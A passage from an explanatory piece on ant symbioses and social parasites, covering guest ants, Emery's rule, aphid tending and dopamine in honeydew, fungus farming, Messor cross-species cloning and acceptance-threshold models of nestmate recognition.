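If guests reduce a colony's output by a tenth, the colony is better off with them once the yearly risk of a raid is above about 17%. These figures are only an illustration. In the wild, a colony can lose its whole nest in a raid, which would make guests worthwhile at a lower risk, but guests also reduce the number of new colonies by disabling young queens.

Guests occupy more than 80% of the nests of *S. amabilis*, according to Yong, but a similar guest lives in fewer than 6% of the nests of another fungus-farmer, *Trachymyrmex zeteki*. The team expected *T. zeteki* to suffer few raids. A survey across many sites could test the idea by checking whether guests are more common where raiders are more common. Even if they are, that would not show that hosts have evolved to welcome guests, because unguarded colonies may die out in places with many raiders.

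The guests stay with one host colony for life and die when it dies, so by defending the hosts they protect their own food and brood. The same dependence should limit how much they take from the hosts in years without attacks.

Boot, Sozanski and colleagues (2026), in *Guest-ant social parasites avoid conflict with social hosts using venom signaling*, studied how the two species avoid killing each other. They analysed 51 videos of one guest meeting five hosts in a small dish with a piece of fungus garden. The hosts came from colonies without guests, so fights were more likely than in a shared nest.

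The hosts started most of the conflicts. They made 89 direct attacks, mostly bites and lunges, while the guests stung 25 times. Whenever a bite and a sting both occurred, the bite came first. The guests more often raised or waved their abdomens (92 times), which in this species releases venom into the air. They usually responded by raising their abdomens before any bite, and mostly waved them or stung after one.

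Hosts backed away, turned aside or tucked in their antennae more often in encounters where the guest raised its abdomen or stung from between its legs, but not significantly more often in those where it waved its abdomen or swiped sideways with its sting. The guest clearly ended the encounter in 25 cases and the host in nine, so the display may work partly by giving the guest a chance to leave.

Boot and colleagues interpret the raised abdomen as an honest threat. In their view, a host that backs off avoids being stung, and the guest saves venom. By their measurements, a guest holds only enough venom for about nine stings, and killing a host reliably takes three, so a full supply is enough for about three hosts. Hosts outnumber guests by at least two to one in the nest, and some guests lose legs or antennae to host bites.

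A simpler explanation may be that the fumes irritate the hosts enough to drive them back. In that case, the fumes are a weak weapon and need not carry information about what the guest will do next. The researchers inferred the release of venom from the guests' posture and did not vary how much reached the hosts. Testing guests with blocked stings, which could still raise their abdomens, would help separate the effect of the posture from that of the venom.

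Scent may also play a part. The review *Mutualistic interactions between ants and fungi* attributes the guests' success to chemical insignificance, meaning that they carry very little scent. Chemical analysis has also found that their scent differs from their hosts'. Both could be true, since a faint scent can still be a different blend. But neither scent nor venom alone explains a relationship in which hosts sometimes attack their guests, especially when either species is producing young queens and males.

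### Why parasites are often related to their hosts

In the early twentieth century the Italian entomologist Carlo Emery noticed that parasitic ants tend to live with close relatives, a pattern now called Emery's rule. Biologists distinguish a strict version, in which the host is the parasite's closest living relative, from a loose version, in which the two belong to the same genus or to closely related ones. *Myrmica karavajevi* fits the loose version because it belongs to the same group of species as its hosts but is not the closest relative of any of them.

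The pattern exists partly because related ants share many signals, and a parasite can use a signal only if its hosts respond to it. Takasuka makes this point about the two *Lasius* takeovers, in which parasite and host both recognise formic acid as a sign of danger.

Another explanation is that some parasites first exploited colonies of their own species. *Frequent Queen Replacement and Presence of Unrelated Queens in Colonies* describes how colonies with several queens sometimes adopt a foreign queen of the same species. If such a queen produces mostly new queens and males and few workers, she already lives much like an inquiline. Her descendants could then become a separate species whose closest relative is its host. This would account for the strict version of the rule, but it poorly explains parasites that kill the host queen. The paper calls the origin of these parasites enigmatic.

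A parasite may also fit the strict version at first and only the loose one later. If it moves to another host, or its original host splits into two species, the parasite and its current host are no longer each other's closest relatives, even though parasitism began in the same way. Fitting only the loose version is therefore weak evidence against an origin within the host species.

Some parasites are exceptions that cannot rely on family resemblance to their hosts and need other methods. *Polyrhachis lamellidens* belongs to a different genus from its carpenter ant hosts, and its queen rubs host workers before she tries to enter the colony. *Megalomyrmex* guests are even more distantly related to their fungus-farming hosts. Adams and colleagues describe parasitism between such distantly related ants as rare. These guests rely on a venom that affects both hosts and raiders.

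Relatedness also makes mimicry hard to recognise. If parasite and host smell alike, the parasite may have evolved to match the host, or both may have inherited the scent from a common ancestor. Casacci and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities by comparing *M. karavajevi* with a third species, *Myrmica sabuleti*, the host of the large blue. Two compounds distinguish the scents of *M. sabuleti* and *M. scabrinodis*. The compound typical of *M. scabrinodis*, the parasite's usual host, makes up roughly a tenth of the parasite's scent, while the one typical of *M. sabuleti* makes up only about 1%. This is consistent with adaptation to the host, but two compounds are limited evidence, and the researchers say the claim needs a formal test.

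Family trees are better at showing separate origins. Takasuka cites two, including the one in *A DNA and morphology based phylogenetic framework of the ant genus Lasius* (Maruyama, Steiner and colleagues, 2008), as evidence that *L. orientalis* and *L. umbratus* come from lineages that became parasitic independently. If so, they also evolved killing by spray independently. *Lasius reginae* belongs to the same parasitic lineage as *L. umbratus*, but its queen kills the host queen directly, by throttling her. The method has therefore changed at least once within that lineage, though the methods of a few living species are not enough to show which came first.

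### Losing workers and losing genes

Inquilines tend to have small queens, few or no workers and reduced mouthparts. *A caste differentiation mutant elucidates the evolution of socially parasitic ants* (Trible, Arsenault and Kronauer, 2023) describes a case in which several of these traits appeared together, although biologists had long assumed that they built up gradually. In a strain of the clonal raider ant, a species that reproduces without mating, some individuals that would normally have become workers developed queen-like traits such as wings. These mutants arose directly from the free-living strain and cannot live without ordinary workers. They carry a mutated supergene, a block of neighbouring genes that ants inherit together.

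The mutants show that a sudden origin is possible, and they fit the idea that parasites begin within their own species. They do not show that wild inquilines arose this way. The mutants still live with their own species, while a parasitic species also has to stop interbreeding with its host and find new colonies in the wild.

An ant that depends on host workers no longer needs every gene its ancestors needed. Selection normally removes mutations that damage a useful gene, because the animals that carry them leave fewer offspring. If the gene has become useless, the damage does no harm and can spread by chance. Biologists call the resulting loss of genes genome erosion. For example, workerless parasites of leaf-cutting ants have lost many genes for smell receptors, which free-living ants use for foraging and communication within the colony.

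Erosion is evidence that selection on those genes has weakened, and it gives a rough idea of how long ago. The estimate is unreliable because chance has more influence in small populations, so a rare parasite may lose genes faster than a common one of the same age. A damaged gene also doesn't show whether parasitism caused the loss, since the lineage may have lost the gene earlier and become more likely to turn parasitic as a result.

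Lost genes could make it very difficult for a parasitic ant species to return to independent life. A species might regain workers if it still had the genes for them, but it is unlikely to regain dozens of lost receptors. This would be entrenchment, the inability of a dependent lineage to evolve back to independent life.

### Ant-shaped beetles and guests in amber

Rove beetles that live with army ants have repeatedly evolved the shape of an ant, with a narrow waist, long legs and bent antennae. Family trees built from DNA place ant-shaped beetles from the Americas, Africa and Asia on separate branches among ordinary-looking relatives, so they did not inherit the shape from one ant-shaped ancestor.

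Such repetition is good evidence that life with army ants favours this shape. It does not show whether the shape deceives the ants' sense of touch, protects the beetle from birds, or both. Von Beeren and colleagues found a link between body shape and attacks, and comparing several independent origins would also help to separate the effect of shape from that of ancestry.

A dated family tree puts limits on when each change happened. Suppose an ant-shaped lineage split from its nearest ordinary-looking relatives 40 million years ago, and its living members last shared an ancestor 15 million years ago. If they all inherited the shape from that ancestor, the shape evolved between those dates. The tree cannot narrow the interval further, and the dates depend on fossils and on assumptions about how fast DNA changes.

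A beetle preserved in Indian amber, which is hardened tree resin, dates from the Eocene, an epoch that began about 56 million years ago. It belongs to the same group as *Diartiger*, the Japanese beetle that takes food from workers' mouths. The fossil has tufts of hair like those that living members of the group use to offer secretions to ants, but the plates on its back are separate, whereas those of living species are fused. The group had therefore acquired only some of its specialised features by then.

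Cretaceous amber from Myanmar contains a clown beetle that resembles beetles that live as guests of ants today. Most ants known from that amber belong to lineages that have since died out. If the beetle lived with them, its relatives must have moved to other hosts later, which would mean that guests can outlast the ants they first exploited.

Amber preserves anatomy much better than behaviour. Hair tufts, armour and grooves for the legs suggest that a fossil beetle lived with ants, because living guests have them, but some of these features also protect beetles from enemies other than ants. A beetle and an ant in the same piece of resin may have met only there. A fossil also gives only a minimum age for its lineage, which already existed when the resin trapped the animal. Guests that hid deep in the soil were unlikely to touch resin, so their absence from a deposit is weak evidence that they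 didn't exist.

Living species are an incomplete record too. Analyses of family trees suggest that takeover by a parasitic queen has evolved at least 60 times in ants and inquilinism at least 40 times. Only about 100 inquiline species are known, an average of about two and a half per origin. Inquilines may rarely split into new species, or they may soon die out because they are rare and depend on one or a few hosts. Living species can't show which explanation is right, because an inquiline lineage that died out without leaving fossils is missing from the family tree.

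Returns to independent life are just as hard to detect. If a free-living species is more closely related to one parasite than that parasite is to another, parasitism may have evolved separately in the two parasites, or it may have evolved once and been lost in the free-living species. Both histories require two changes. Researchers usually choose between them by assuming how likely each change is, and many assume that a parasite without workers never regains them. A tree built on that assumption can't be evidence that returns never happen.

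The missing lineages also make it harder to compare when beetles and ants began exploiting ant colonies. One estimate dates the first parasitic ants to about 16 million years ago, long after the beetle in the Cretaceous amber, so beetles may have exploited ants tens of millions of years before other ants did. But a parasitic queen looks much like any other queen, so nobody would recognise an older one in amber without a living descendant or a telltale feature.

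## Aphids, fungi and caterpillars that ants tend: removal experiments and evolutionary history

Aphids, some caterpillars and cultivated fungi regularly give ants food, and ants look after them in return. *Megalomyrmex* guests, by contrast, benefit their hosts only where raiders are common.

A species that ants tend can do well or badly in three respects: whether its lineage survives, how its individuals fare, and how much control it has over where it goes and when it breeds. Researchers can judge how individuals fare only roughly, from growth, fertility and lifespan. A species can do well in one respect and badly in another, and most experiments cover only one.

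### Honeydew for protection and hygiene

Ants drink honeydew straight from the aphids, which stops it from fouling a crowded aphid colony. Offenberg (2001), in *Balancing between mutualism and exploitation*, lists other services that ants provide. They carry away dead aphids and shed skins, drive off enemies, move aphids to feeding places, shelter them and care for their young.

Some ants keep aphids through the winter, on roots inside the nest or as eggs. The English naturalist John Lubbock described in 1882 how ants took aphid eggs into their nest in autumn, looked after them until March and then put the young aphids on daisy shoots. Eggs produce no honeydew, so the colony gets no food in return until spring.

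To measure what ants do for aphids, researchers put a physical or chemical barrier around some plants and compare them with plants that ants can reach. Anjos, Tena and colleagues (2022), in *The effects of ants on pest control*, combined 52 studies of this kind on 17 crops. They expressed the results as Hedges' g, which puts different experiments on one scale:

g = J × (m₁ − m₀) / s

Here m₁ is the average number of insects with ants, m₀ is the average without ants, s is the standard deviation and J is a small correction for sample size. Honeydew-producing pests were more abundant with ants (g = 0.60, 95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.99). If the numbers followed a bell curve, the average plant with ants would have more of these pests than about 73% of plants without ants. Other pests (g = −0.52) and the pests' natural enemies were less abundant with ants.

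The first figure measures more than the exchange, because 84 of the 220 cases in the honeydew group involved the California red scale, a citrus pest that produces no honeydew. Anjos and colleagues included it because its numbers rise when ants tend other insects on the same part of the plant. Ants that guard one insect apparently protect its neighbours too. All the cases in this group came from fields with a single crop, so the effect could differ in more varied vegetation.

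Kudo, Aonuma and Hasegawa (2021), in *A symbiotic aphid selfishly manipulates attending ants via dopamine in honeydew*, studied *Macrosiphoniella yomogicola*, an aphid that lives on mugwort in northern Japan. Its colonies soon die out if researchers remove the ants that tend them. The ants depend less on the aphids because they can find other food. *Disruption of Ant-Aphid Mutualism in Canopy Enhances the Abundance of Beetles* describes a three-year experiment that cut the ant *Lasius fuliginosus* off from aphids in the treetops. The number of ants on the forest floor fell by 27.4% in the large experimental plot.

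Ants may also favour one aphid species over another. In *Coexistence through mutualist-dependent reversal of competitive hierarchies*, ants reversed the outcome of competition between two aphid species on the same plant. Researchers who counted only the favoured species would miss the harm to its competitor.

### What protection costs an aphid

Ants can make aphids more numerous while each aphid grows less. *Cost and benefit of ant attendance for Aphis craccivora* reports laboratory measurements of both effects. When *Lasius niger*, the common garden ant, was present, ladybird larvae left plants sooner and ate a smaller share of the aphids. But the ants also doubled how often each aphid excreted honeydew when a plant held five aphids, though not when it held 100.

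An aphid that excretes more has to drink more sap, and may absorb less of the food in it. *Perianal Structures in Non-Myrmecophilous Aphids (Hemiptera, Aphididae)* summarises Stadler and Dixon's argument that such aphids gain protection but grow less well as a result. *Unique haplotypes in ant-attended aphids and widespread haplotypes in non-attended aphids* cites studies in which tended aphids had smaller bodies or fewer embryos. Cotton aphids tended by fire ants were also smaller than untended ones in *Contrasting Effects of Mutualistic Ants (Solenopsis invicta) and Predatory Ladybugs*.

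The small size of protected aphids does not clearly show that producing honeydew slows their growth, because they may be more crowded, and crowding alone could stunt them. The experiment with five and 100 aphids is more informative because it compared plants with the same number of aphids. Even if producing honeydew does slow growth, aphids may still benefit from protection, because a small aphid that survives can leave more descendants than a large one that a ladybird eats early.

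### When ants eat their aphids

Offenberg tested when ants stop tending aphids and start eating them. He gave a laboratory colony of about 500 *Lasius niger* workers four diets, with or without honey solution and with or without dead insects. The ants could also cross a narrow bridge to bean plants infested with black bean aphids. A camera above the bridge showed which ants came back swollen with honeydew and which carried an aphid.

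| Measure | Diets without honey | Diets with honey |
|---|---|---|
| Returning ants full of honeydew | 15.1% | 2.7% |
| Returning ants carrying an aphid | 1.9% | 12.1% |
| Aphids taken per half-hour | 0.14 mg | 1.20 mg |
| Ants on the bean plants at the end | 125 | 14 |
| Aphids left at the end | 199 mg | 100 mg |

About as many ants crossed the bridge as before, but with honey available they mostly stopped collecting honeydew and hunted more. Hunting seems to explain most of the lost aphids. Each test diet lasted about two days, or 96 half-hours, and ants with honey took about 1.05 milligrams more aphids per half-hour. At that rate they would have taken an extra 101 milligrams, almost exactly the difference in the last row. This estimate is rough because Offenberg filmed only part of each day and the aphids were breeding throughout.

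The experiment used one colony, whose workers took about 51 aphids an hour with honey and 12 without it. A second colony responded in the same way.

Dead insects in the diet made no significant difference. This counts against the entomologist A. J. Pontin's suggestion that ants eat their aphids when other prey is scarce. Offenberg proposes that workers need sugar for everything they do, while protein goes mainly to the queen and the larvae. A colony that ate its only source of sugar would soon run short of energy. Once it has enough sugar from elsewhere, its aphids are more useful as meat. In the wild, the extra sugar could come from fruit or from nectar glands on leaves. The glands may therefore help a plant by leading ants to neglect or eat the aphids on it.

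A large number of aphids may produce surplus honeydew. Sakata (1995), in *Density‐dependent predation of the ant Lasius niger*, observed ants on chestnut trees eating aphids of two species as well as collecting their honeydew. Predation on newly introduced aphids rose with the number of aphids per ant. Each worker kept to one aphid species even if her nestmates tended the other. Workers were less likely to eat an aphid that nestmates had tended, or one that had given nestmates honeydew.

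These results suggest that ant protection burdens aphids differently in small and large groups. Each aphid has to produce more honeydew in a small group and is more likely to be surplus and be eaten in a large one. The evidence comes from different aphid species, although *Lasius niger* was the ant in both cases.

Ants may recognise tended aphids partly by scent. When experimenters put untended bird cherry-oat aphids on a plant where *Lasius niger* was already tending a colony of the same species, the ants attacked and removed them. The ants removed very few aphids that ants had tended before, and they spent longer examining extracts from tended aphids than from untended ones. An aphid that strays from the ants that usually tend it could therefore lose its protection.

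Kudo and colleagues mention another case in which *Lasius japonicus* ate the aphids that secreted less honeydew. Disease could also put an aphid at risk of being eaten, since *Infected connections* found that ants were less eager to drink honeydew from aphids infected with the bacterium *Serratia symbiotica*. The red form of *M. yomogicola* produces less nutritious honeydew than the green form, but *Lasius japonicus* doesn't eat the red aphids.

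### Restraining movement and changing reproduction

Ants bite the wings off some aphids, and substances from ants' glands can stop wings developing. Oliver, Mashanova and colleagues (2007), in *Ant semiochemicals limit apterous aphid dispersal*, found that ants also slow down wingless aphids. According to Imperial College London's *Herding aphids* (2007), the researchers filmed aphids on clean filter paper and on paper that ants had walked over, and the aphids walked much more slowly where ants had been. No ants were on the paper at the time, so something they had left behind must have caused the difference. In another test, ants made aphids slower to leave a dead leaf, which aphids normally do to look for food.

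Staying near the ants could help or harm the aphids. If aphids walk away mainly to escape enemies, ant footprints may be a sign of safety, and staying saves effort. If they walk away to avoid crowding or to start new colonies, staying could leave them with fewer descendants. Oliver and colleagues leave both possibilities open in the paper, but one of them, Vincent Jansen, said in the press release that the aphids "are manipulated to their disadvantage". Walking speed alone can't settle the question, so a better test would compare how many descendants aphids leave if they stay near the ants and if they move away.

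Aphids that stay put also face parasitic wasps that can evade the ants, according to Discover's *Ants herd aphids with tranquilisers in their footsteps*. When tended aphids do reach a new plant, ants have often carried them to one inside the ants' own territory. The study of unique haplotypes, which are sets of DNA variants inherited together, found local ones in tended aphids and widespread ones in untended aphids. This pattern is expected if tended populations rarely exchange migrants, though species can differ in how far they travel for other reasons.

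Ants also affect how fast aphids reproduce. Without ants, the red form of *M. yomogicola* breeds faster than the green form, but when *Lasius japonicus* ants tend them, the green form breeds just as fast. Hokkaido University's *Ants* reports that aphid colonies with 65% green and 35% red aphids attract the most ants and the most vigorous protection. Kudo and colleagues write that the ants "intentionally maintain" both forms. The experiments show that ants affect the balance between the forms, but not that they intend to. Nobody knows what the ant colony gains from the red aphids.

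### Is the food always a reward?

Honeydew may influence the ants as well as feed them. Kudo and colleagues noticed that *Lasius japonicus* workers were more aggressive after visiting *M. yomogicola* than on their way up the plant. They collected honeydew from the crops of 59 workers and found that it contained dopamine, which carries signals in the nervous system.

The researchers then fed dopamine to other workers and counted their hostile acts towards a ladybird. More dopamine made the ants more aggressive, and a drug that blocks dopamine reduced the effect. In their fitted model, the concentration found in the honeydew would produce about 1.9 times as many hostile acts as the lowest dose tested. Sugar water alone had no clear effect, and artificial honeydew without dopamine made the ants calmer, so a full stomach is unlikely to explain the aggression.

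The amount of dopamine the aphids supply is less certain. The researchers detected it in only eight of 26 samples of honeydew taken directly from the aphids, although their method would have missed small amounts. Kudo and colleagues call the effect selfish manipulation by the aphids and argue that it undermines the view of aphids as the ants' domestic animals. But an ant that defends a good source of sugar also helps her own colony, so the dopamine could benefit both aphids and ants.

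The question is harder to answer for caterpillars of the butterfly family Lycaenidae. *Tools of the trade* reports that about 75% of the family's roughly 5,200 species live with ants, in relationships that range from mutualism to parasitism. The large blues that eat ant brood belong to this family. Many other caterpillars have a gland that secretes a sugary liquid for ants. Some draw the droplet back in before the ants can drink it, so they attract guards without feeding them.

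Ants can learn to treat a caterpillar as a source of food. *Ants Use Partner Specific Odors to Learn to Recognize a Mutualistic Partner* tested this with *Narathura japonica* caterpillars and the ant *Pristomyrmex punctatus*. Ants that had met the caterpillars learned to recognise them by scent. Experienced and inexperienced ants treated glass dummies carrying only solvent the same way, so experience had not simply made ants more likely to tend any object. This learning should favour caterpillars that provide food, but a caterpillar could also benefit from its scent without providing food each time.

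Hojo and colleagues reported in 2015 that caterpillar secretions altered dopamine in ants' brains and kept the ants in attendance. Kudo and colleagues add that such secretions make ants more aggressive. If the secretions keep ants in attendance regardless of what the ants gain, their attendance isn't evidence of a fair exchange. *Origanum vulgare terpenoids modulate Myrmica scabrinodis brain biogenic amines and ant behaviour* argues that some supposed mutualisms may be parasitic because the ant "is not receiving an actual reward".

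A change in the ants' brain dopamine doesn't prove that the caterpillars deceive them, however. *The Role of Biogenic Amines in Social Insects* reports that seven days without food lowered dopamine in the brains of *Formica japonica* workers, so feeding can affect the same chemistry without any deception. A better test is whether the colony benefits from tending caterpillars. Researchers could give two groups of ant colonies the same food, allow only one group to tend caterpillars and compare how much brood they raise. If the colonies with caterpillars raised less brood, the secretion would be a lure even though it contained sugar.

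### Fungus farms

Leaf-cutting ants and their relatives, known as attines, cannot live without the fungi they grow for food. *The fungus Escovopsis*, a review of a parasite of attine fungus gardens, describes two kinds of farming. In lower agriculture, which most attines practise, workers feed insect droppings and dead plant and animal matter to a fungus that can still live outside the nest. In higher agriculture, the fungus can live only in the nest and produces swollen, nutrient-rich thread tips called gongylidia, which workers detach and feed to larvae. Leaf-cutting ants practise higher agriculture and supply their fungus mainly with fresh plant material.

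A young queen carries a pellet of fungus from her birth nest on her mating flight and uses it to start her own garden. *Monoculture of Leafcutter Ant Gardens* examined pellets from 28 queens of the Texas leafcutter, *Atta texana*. On average, a pellet could start about 540 separate growths on a culture plate, and it probably contained at least several thousand cells. DNA fingerprinting of established nests found a single crop strain in each, apart from small differences explained by new mutations.

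Young queens carry the fungus with them, so it spreads when the ants reproduce successfully. This gives the ants and their crop a common interest, but their lineages aren't permanently paired. *Antagonistic Bacterial Interactions Help Shape Host-Symbiont Dynamics within the Fungus-Growing Ant-Microbe Mutualism* notes that ants have often acquired different crop strains over evolutionary time.

*The Evolutionary Innovation of Nutritional Symbioses in Leaf-Cutter Ants* reports that one fungus and five or six groups of bacteria dominate the ants' gardens, although the decaying leaves could feed many other microbes. Ants suppress competing microbes, and many carry bacteria on their bodies that produce antibiotics against specialised parasites of the crop. Workers of the leafcutter *Acromyrmex* also recognise and remove foreign strains of the crop fungus.

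The fungi probably help to maintain this monoculture. Poulsen and Currie (2010), in *Symbiont Interactions in a Tripartite Mutualism*, explain that genetically different strains can harm one another when they mix, which may prevent a colony from growing several at once. The ants' weeding also benefits the resident strain by protecting it from rivals.

Estimates of when ants began farming fungi have shifted earlier. *Parasites may help stabilize cooperative relationships* gives about 45 million years ago, while *The evolution of abdominal microbiomes in fungus‐growing ants* gives 55 to 60 million. The *Escovopsis* review gives about 66 million, around the time of the asteroid impact at the end of the Cretaceous, and *Reciprocal genomic evolution in the ant–fungus agricultural symbiosis* also places the origin shortly after the impact. These dates come from family trees and have wide margins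 of error, so they can't show whether the impact led to farming. The later steps are clearer in outline. Ants permanently domesticated a crop with gongylidia about 25 to 30 million years ago, and leafcutters appeared about 15 to 20 million years ago.

How farming began is also open to dispute. *Insect – fungus interactions* mentions a recent hypothesis that the ants took over an existing partnership between fungi and other insects.

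The ants and the fungi lost their independence separately. Attine ants can no longer make arginine, an amino acid they need, and get it from the fungi they grow. Even the ants that practise lower agriculture cannot abandon farming, though their crops can still live without them. The crops of higher agriculture became dependent too. Their ancestors could break down lignin, the tough material in wood, but the lineage that leafcutters grow has lost part of an enzyme that does this.

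Isolation from wild relatives may have contributed to the domestication of the ants' fungi. *Dry habitats were crucibles of domestication in the evolution of agriculture* used family trees to infer that the ancestors of most major groups of attine ants lived in dry or seasonally dry places. The crops' wild relatives are most common in rainforest, so a fungus that ants carried into savannah would have had few to breed with and could have evolved along with its farmers. This explanation fits the known habitats, but we cannot tell from the family trees whether dryness caused the isolation.

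Failure to find a crop fungus growing wild is weak evidence that it can't live on its own, because fungi are easy to overlook in soil. The evidence is stronger for crops with gongylidia. Their anatomy and digestion have both changed, which makes a return to independent life unlikely and suggests entrenchment.

### A queen that clones another species

*One mother for two species via obligate cross-species cloning in ants* (Juvé, Lutrat and colleagues, 2025) describes an even closer dependence. Queens of the harvester ant *Messor ibericus* lay eggs that develop into males of another species, *Messor structor*. The two species separated more than five million years ago. *M. ibericus* needs these males because its queens can't produce workers with sperm from their own species.

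A queen mates with males of both species and stores their sperm. Her offspring then depend on which nuclear DNA, the main part of an animal's genetic material, goes into each egg:

| Offspring | DNA from the queen's egg | DNA from sperm |
|---|---|---|
| New queen | *M. ibericus* | *M. ibericus* |
| Worker | *M. ibericus* | *M. structor* |
| *M. ibericus* male | *M. ibericus* | None |
| *M. structor* male | None | *M. structor* |

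The last row shows cloning, because the male's nuclear DNA is a copy of what the sperm carried. He inherits only his mitochondria, the energy-producing parts of the cell, from the queen. Researchers don't yet know whether the egg starts without nuclear DNA or loses it after fertilisation.

Juvé and colleagues first found that all 164 *M. ibericus* workers they analysed were hybrids. Some came from Sicily, more than a thousand kilometres from the nearest known *M. structor* colony, so wild males could not have fathered them. They then isolated 16 queens and tested the eggs laid over the next day. About 9% contained only *M. structor* nuclear DNA. Over 18 months, a laboratory colony with one queen produced adult males of both species. These results make accidental mixing of colonies a very unlikely explanation.

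The researchers call this domestication because *M. ibericus* first used sperm from wild males and later began to maintain its own lineage of cloned males. In parts of Europe where both species live, some queens still use sperm from wild males. Wild males had fathered 20 of the 164 workers. Elsewhere, the cloned males have allowed *M. ibericus* to spread well beyond the range of wild *M. structor*.

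The cloned lineage resembles domesticated animals and plants in other ways. It has about a fifth of the genetic diversity of wild *M. structor* and shows signs of accumulating harmful mutations. Its males are nearly hairless, unlike wild males. The researchers found no offspring of cloned males and wild *M. structor* females, and their data suggest that *M. ibericus* queens control when the male eggs develop.

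Some of this evidence would be much the same without domestication. Cloning by itself reduces diversity, as does a rapid spread from a few founders. Juvé and colleagues acknowledge that the hairlessness may come from chance, from a mismatch between the two species' genetic material or from growing up in a different nest. The males' isolation from wild relatives and the queens' control over the males' reproduction are better reasons to call them domesticated.

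The arrangement also looks like successful parasitism by the males, because each cloned male uses an egg that could have carried the queen's own genes. But *M. ibericus* needs these males to produce workers unless wild ones are nearby, so neither species simply exploits the other.

### Survival, welfare and control

The partners differ on the three measures, and none of them does well on all three:

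| Partner | Survival of the lineage | Welfare of individuals | Control over movement and reproduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aphids | Often more numerous with ants; some cannot survive without them | Enemies kill fewer, but some grow less and ants eat others | Ants slow them down, carry them and remove wings |
| Caterpillars that supply food | Some species depend on ants | Ants guard them | Adults fly away to mate and lay eggs |
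| Crops with gongylidia | Have lasted tens of millions of years | Probably does not apply to a fungus | Queens spread them and workers remove rivals |
| Cloned *M. structor* males | Have spread beyond the wild range | Not measured | Cannot reproduce without *M. ibericus* queens |

Welfare is the hardest to assess, because growth and fertility show how well an animal functions, not whether it feels anything. Researchers disagree about whether insects have feelings. A long-lived aphid with few offspring might also be better off than a short-lived one with many, even though natural selection favours the second.

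The partner's lineage seems safest when the ants can't replace it. Offenberg's ants switched from honeydew to honey within two days and ate many of their aphids. An attine colony has no substitute for fungus, and *M. ibericus* has none for *M. structor* sperm. But ants may replace one fungal strain with another, so their dependence on a kind of partner does not protect every lineage of it.

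## Models of when a colony should accept an outsider

Unlike aphids and fungi, most outsiders in an ant nest do not benefit the workers that look after them. But workers that attack every insect with a slightly unusual scent will sometimes attack their own nestmates. In 1989 the biologist H. Kern Reeve worked out how strict an animal should be when it can mistakenly accept an outsider or reject one of its own. His acceptance-threshold models apply signal detection theory, which engineers developed to distinguish messages from noise, to recognition among animals.

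### Where to set the threshold

Suppose a worker compares each insect she meets with her template and gives it a dissimilarity score, with 0 for a perfect match. She rejects any insect that scores above a threshold, t, and accepts the rest. Nestmates vary in scent and some outsiders smell much like them, so their scores overlap, and lowering t to keep out more outsiders also means rejecting more nestmates.

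The average loss per encounter is

L(t) = p × A × Fₒ(t) + (1 − p) × R × [1 − Fₘ(t)]

Here p is the share of encounters with outsiders, A is the loss from admitting an outsider, and R is the loss from rejecting a member. Fₒ(t) and Fₘ(t) are the shares of outsiders and members, respectively, whose dissimilarity is below t.

Raising t slightly admits a few more outsiders and spares a few more members. This is worthwhile as long as the second effect saves more than the first one costs. At the best threshold the two are equal:

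p × A × fₒ(t) = (1 − p) × R × fₘ(t)

The densities fₒ(t) and fₘ(t) measure how common that exact dissimilarity is among outsiders and among members.

In an invented example, members' dissimilarity follows a bell curve with a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.05. For outsiders, the mean is 0.30 and the standard deviation is 0.10. Outsiders make up 1% of encounters, and admitting one does 20 times as much harm as rejecting a member. The best threshold is then about 0.215. In a second case, the outsiders have evolved to smell more like the ants, with a mean of 0.15 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The table gives the result for both kinds of outsider, and for less harmful ones, where admitting one does only twice as much harm as rejecting a member.

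| Outsiders | Cost of admitting one | Best t | Outsiders admitted | Members rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor mimics | 20 | 0.215 | 20% | 1.1% |
| Poor mimics | 2 | 0.253 | 32% | 0.1% |
| Good mimics | 20 | 0.205 | 86% | 1.8% |
| Good mimics | 2 | 0.320 | Over 99.9% | Almost none |

When the harmful outsiders become better mimics, the best threshold hardly changes, but the share of them that gets in rises from 20% to 86%. Keeping that share at 20% would require a threshold of about 0.108, and the workers would then reject 44% of their own nestmates. Over 10,000 encounters, that threshold would cause about 4,750 units of harm, where one unit is the harm from rejecting one nestmate. Admitting every insect would cause 2,000 units and the best threshold about 1,900, so against good mimics even the best threshold is only slightly better than having no guards.

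A colony in this position gains little by becoming stricter. It would gain more from sharper senses or from a scent that differs from the mimic's, which some Danish hosts of the Alcon blue may have evolved. *Evolutionarily stable investments in recognition systems explain patterns of discrimination failure* (Sheehan and Reeve, 2020) models recognition as an investment, which can help explain why discrimination sometimes fails.

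The equation multiplies the frequency of outsiders by the harm of admitting one, so a guest that is ten times rarer has almost the same effect on the threshold as one that does a tenth of the harm. In either case the colony should accept more outsiders, because catching a few more wouldn't make up for the nestmates it would attack by mistake. This could explain many of the guests that ants seem to ignore. Workers might be able to detect them with a stricter threshold, but using it would harm the colony more than the guests do.

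### How well the threshold model fits real colonies

In a review co-written with Reeve, *The evolution of conspecific acceptance threshold models*, Scharf, Suarez and colleagues (2020) found 361 papers that cited his work. Only 45 of them had used the models to make a prediction. The results agreed with the prediction in about 80% of these, disagreed in 9% and partly agreed in the rest. That is a good record, though experiments that find no shift in behaviour may be less likely to be published. One supporting study found that honeybees accept more bees from other colonies when nectar is plentiful and robbery does less damage.

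Most tests of recognition among social insects measure whether workers accept strangers of their own species. Liebert and Starks (2004), in *The action component of recognition systems*, extend the same reasoning to encounters between species. The extension is easy, but nobody has measured all the quantities in the equation for any one guest and its host. The colony's losses are the hardest to measure, and they have to be in the same units, such as the number of new queens and males it produces.

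The example also assumes that the total harm is the sum of the harm each outsider does. That is reasonable for silverfish that each steal a little food, but not for a parasitic *Lasius* queen, since a colony that admits one can lose its own queen. Reeve wrote a separate model for usurpers and cannibals, whose harm does not simply add up.

The models also simplify by assuming that all workers share one threshold. *Distributed nestmate recognition in ants* cites experiments on weaver ants in which each worker responded consistently to similar scents, but workers from the same colony differed in which scents they rejected. If a guest met ten workers and each had an independent 86% chance of accepting it, all ten would accept it less than a quarter of the time. If they all used the same template and threshold, a guest accepted by the first would be accepted by the rest. A colony whose workers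 disagree could therefore be stricter than any one of them, but it would also attack more of its own members.

Workers may not check every insect they meet, either. In honeybees, guards at the entrance of a foreign hive rejected day-old bees, although beekeepers and researchers routinely place such bees inside foreign hives without trouble. *The cuticular hydrocarbon profiles of honey bee workers* suggests that bees inside the hive accept the newcomers because they don't check them, not because they recognise them as their own. If ants behave similarly, a guest's acceptance deep in the nest is little evidence that it could pass the entrance.

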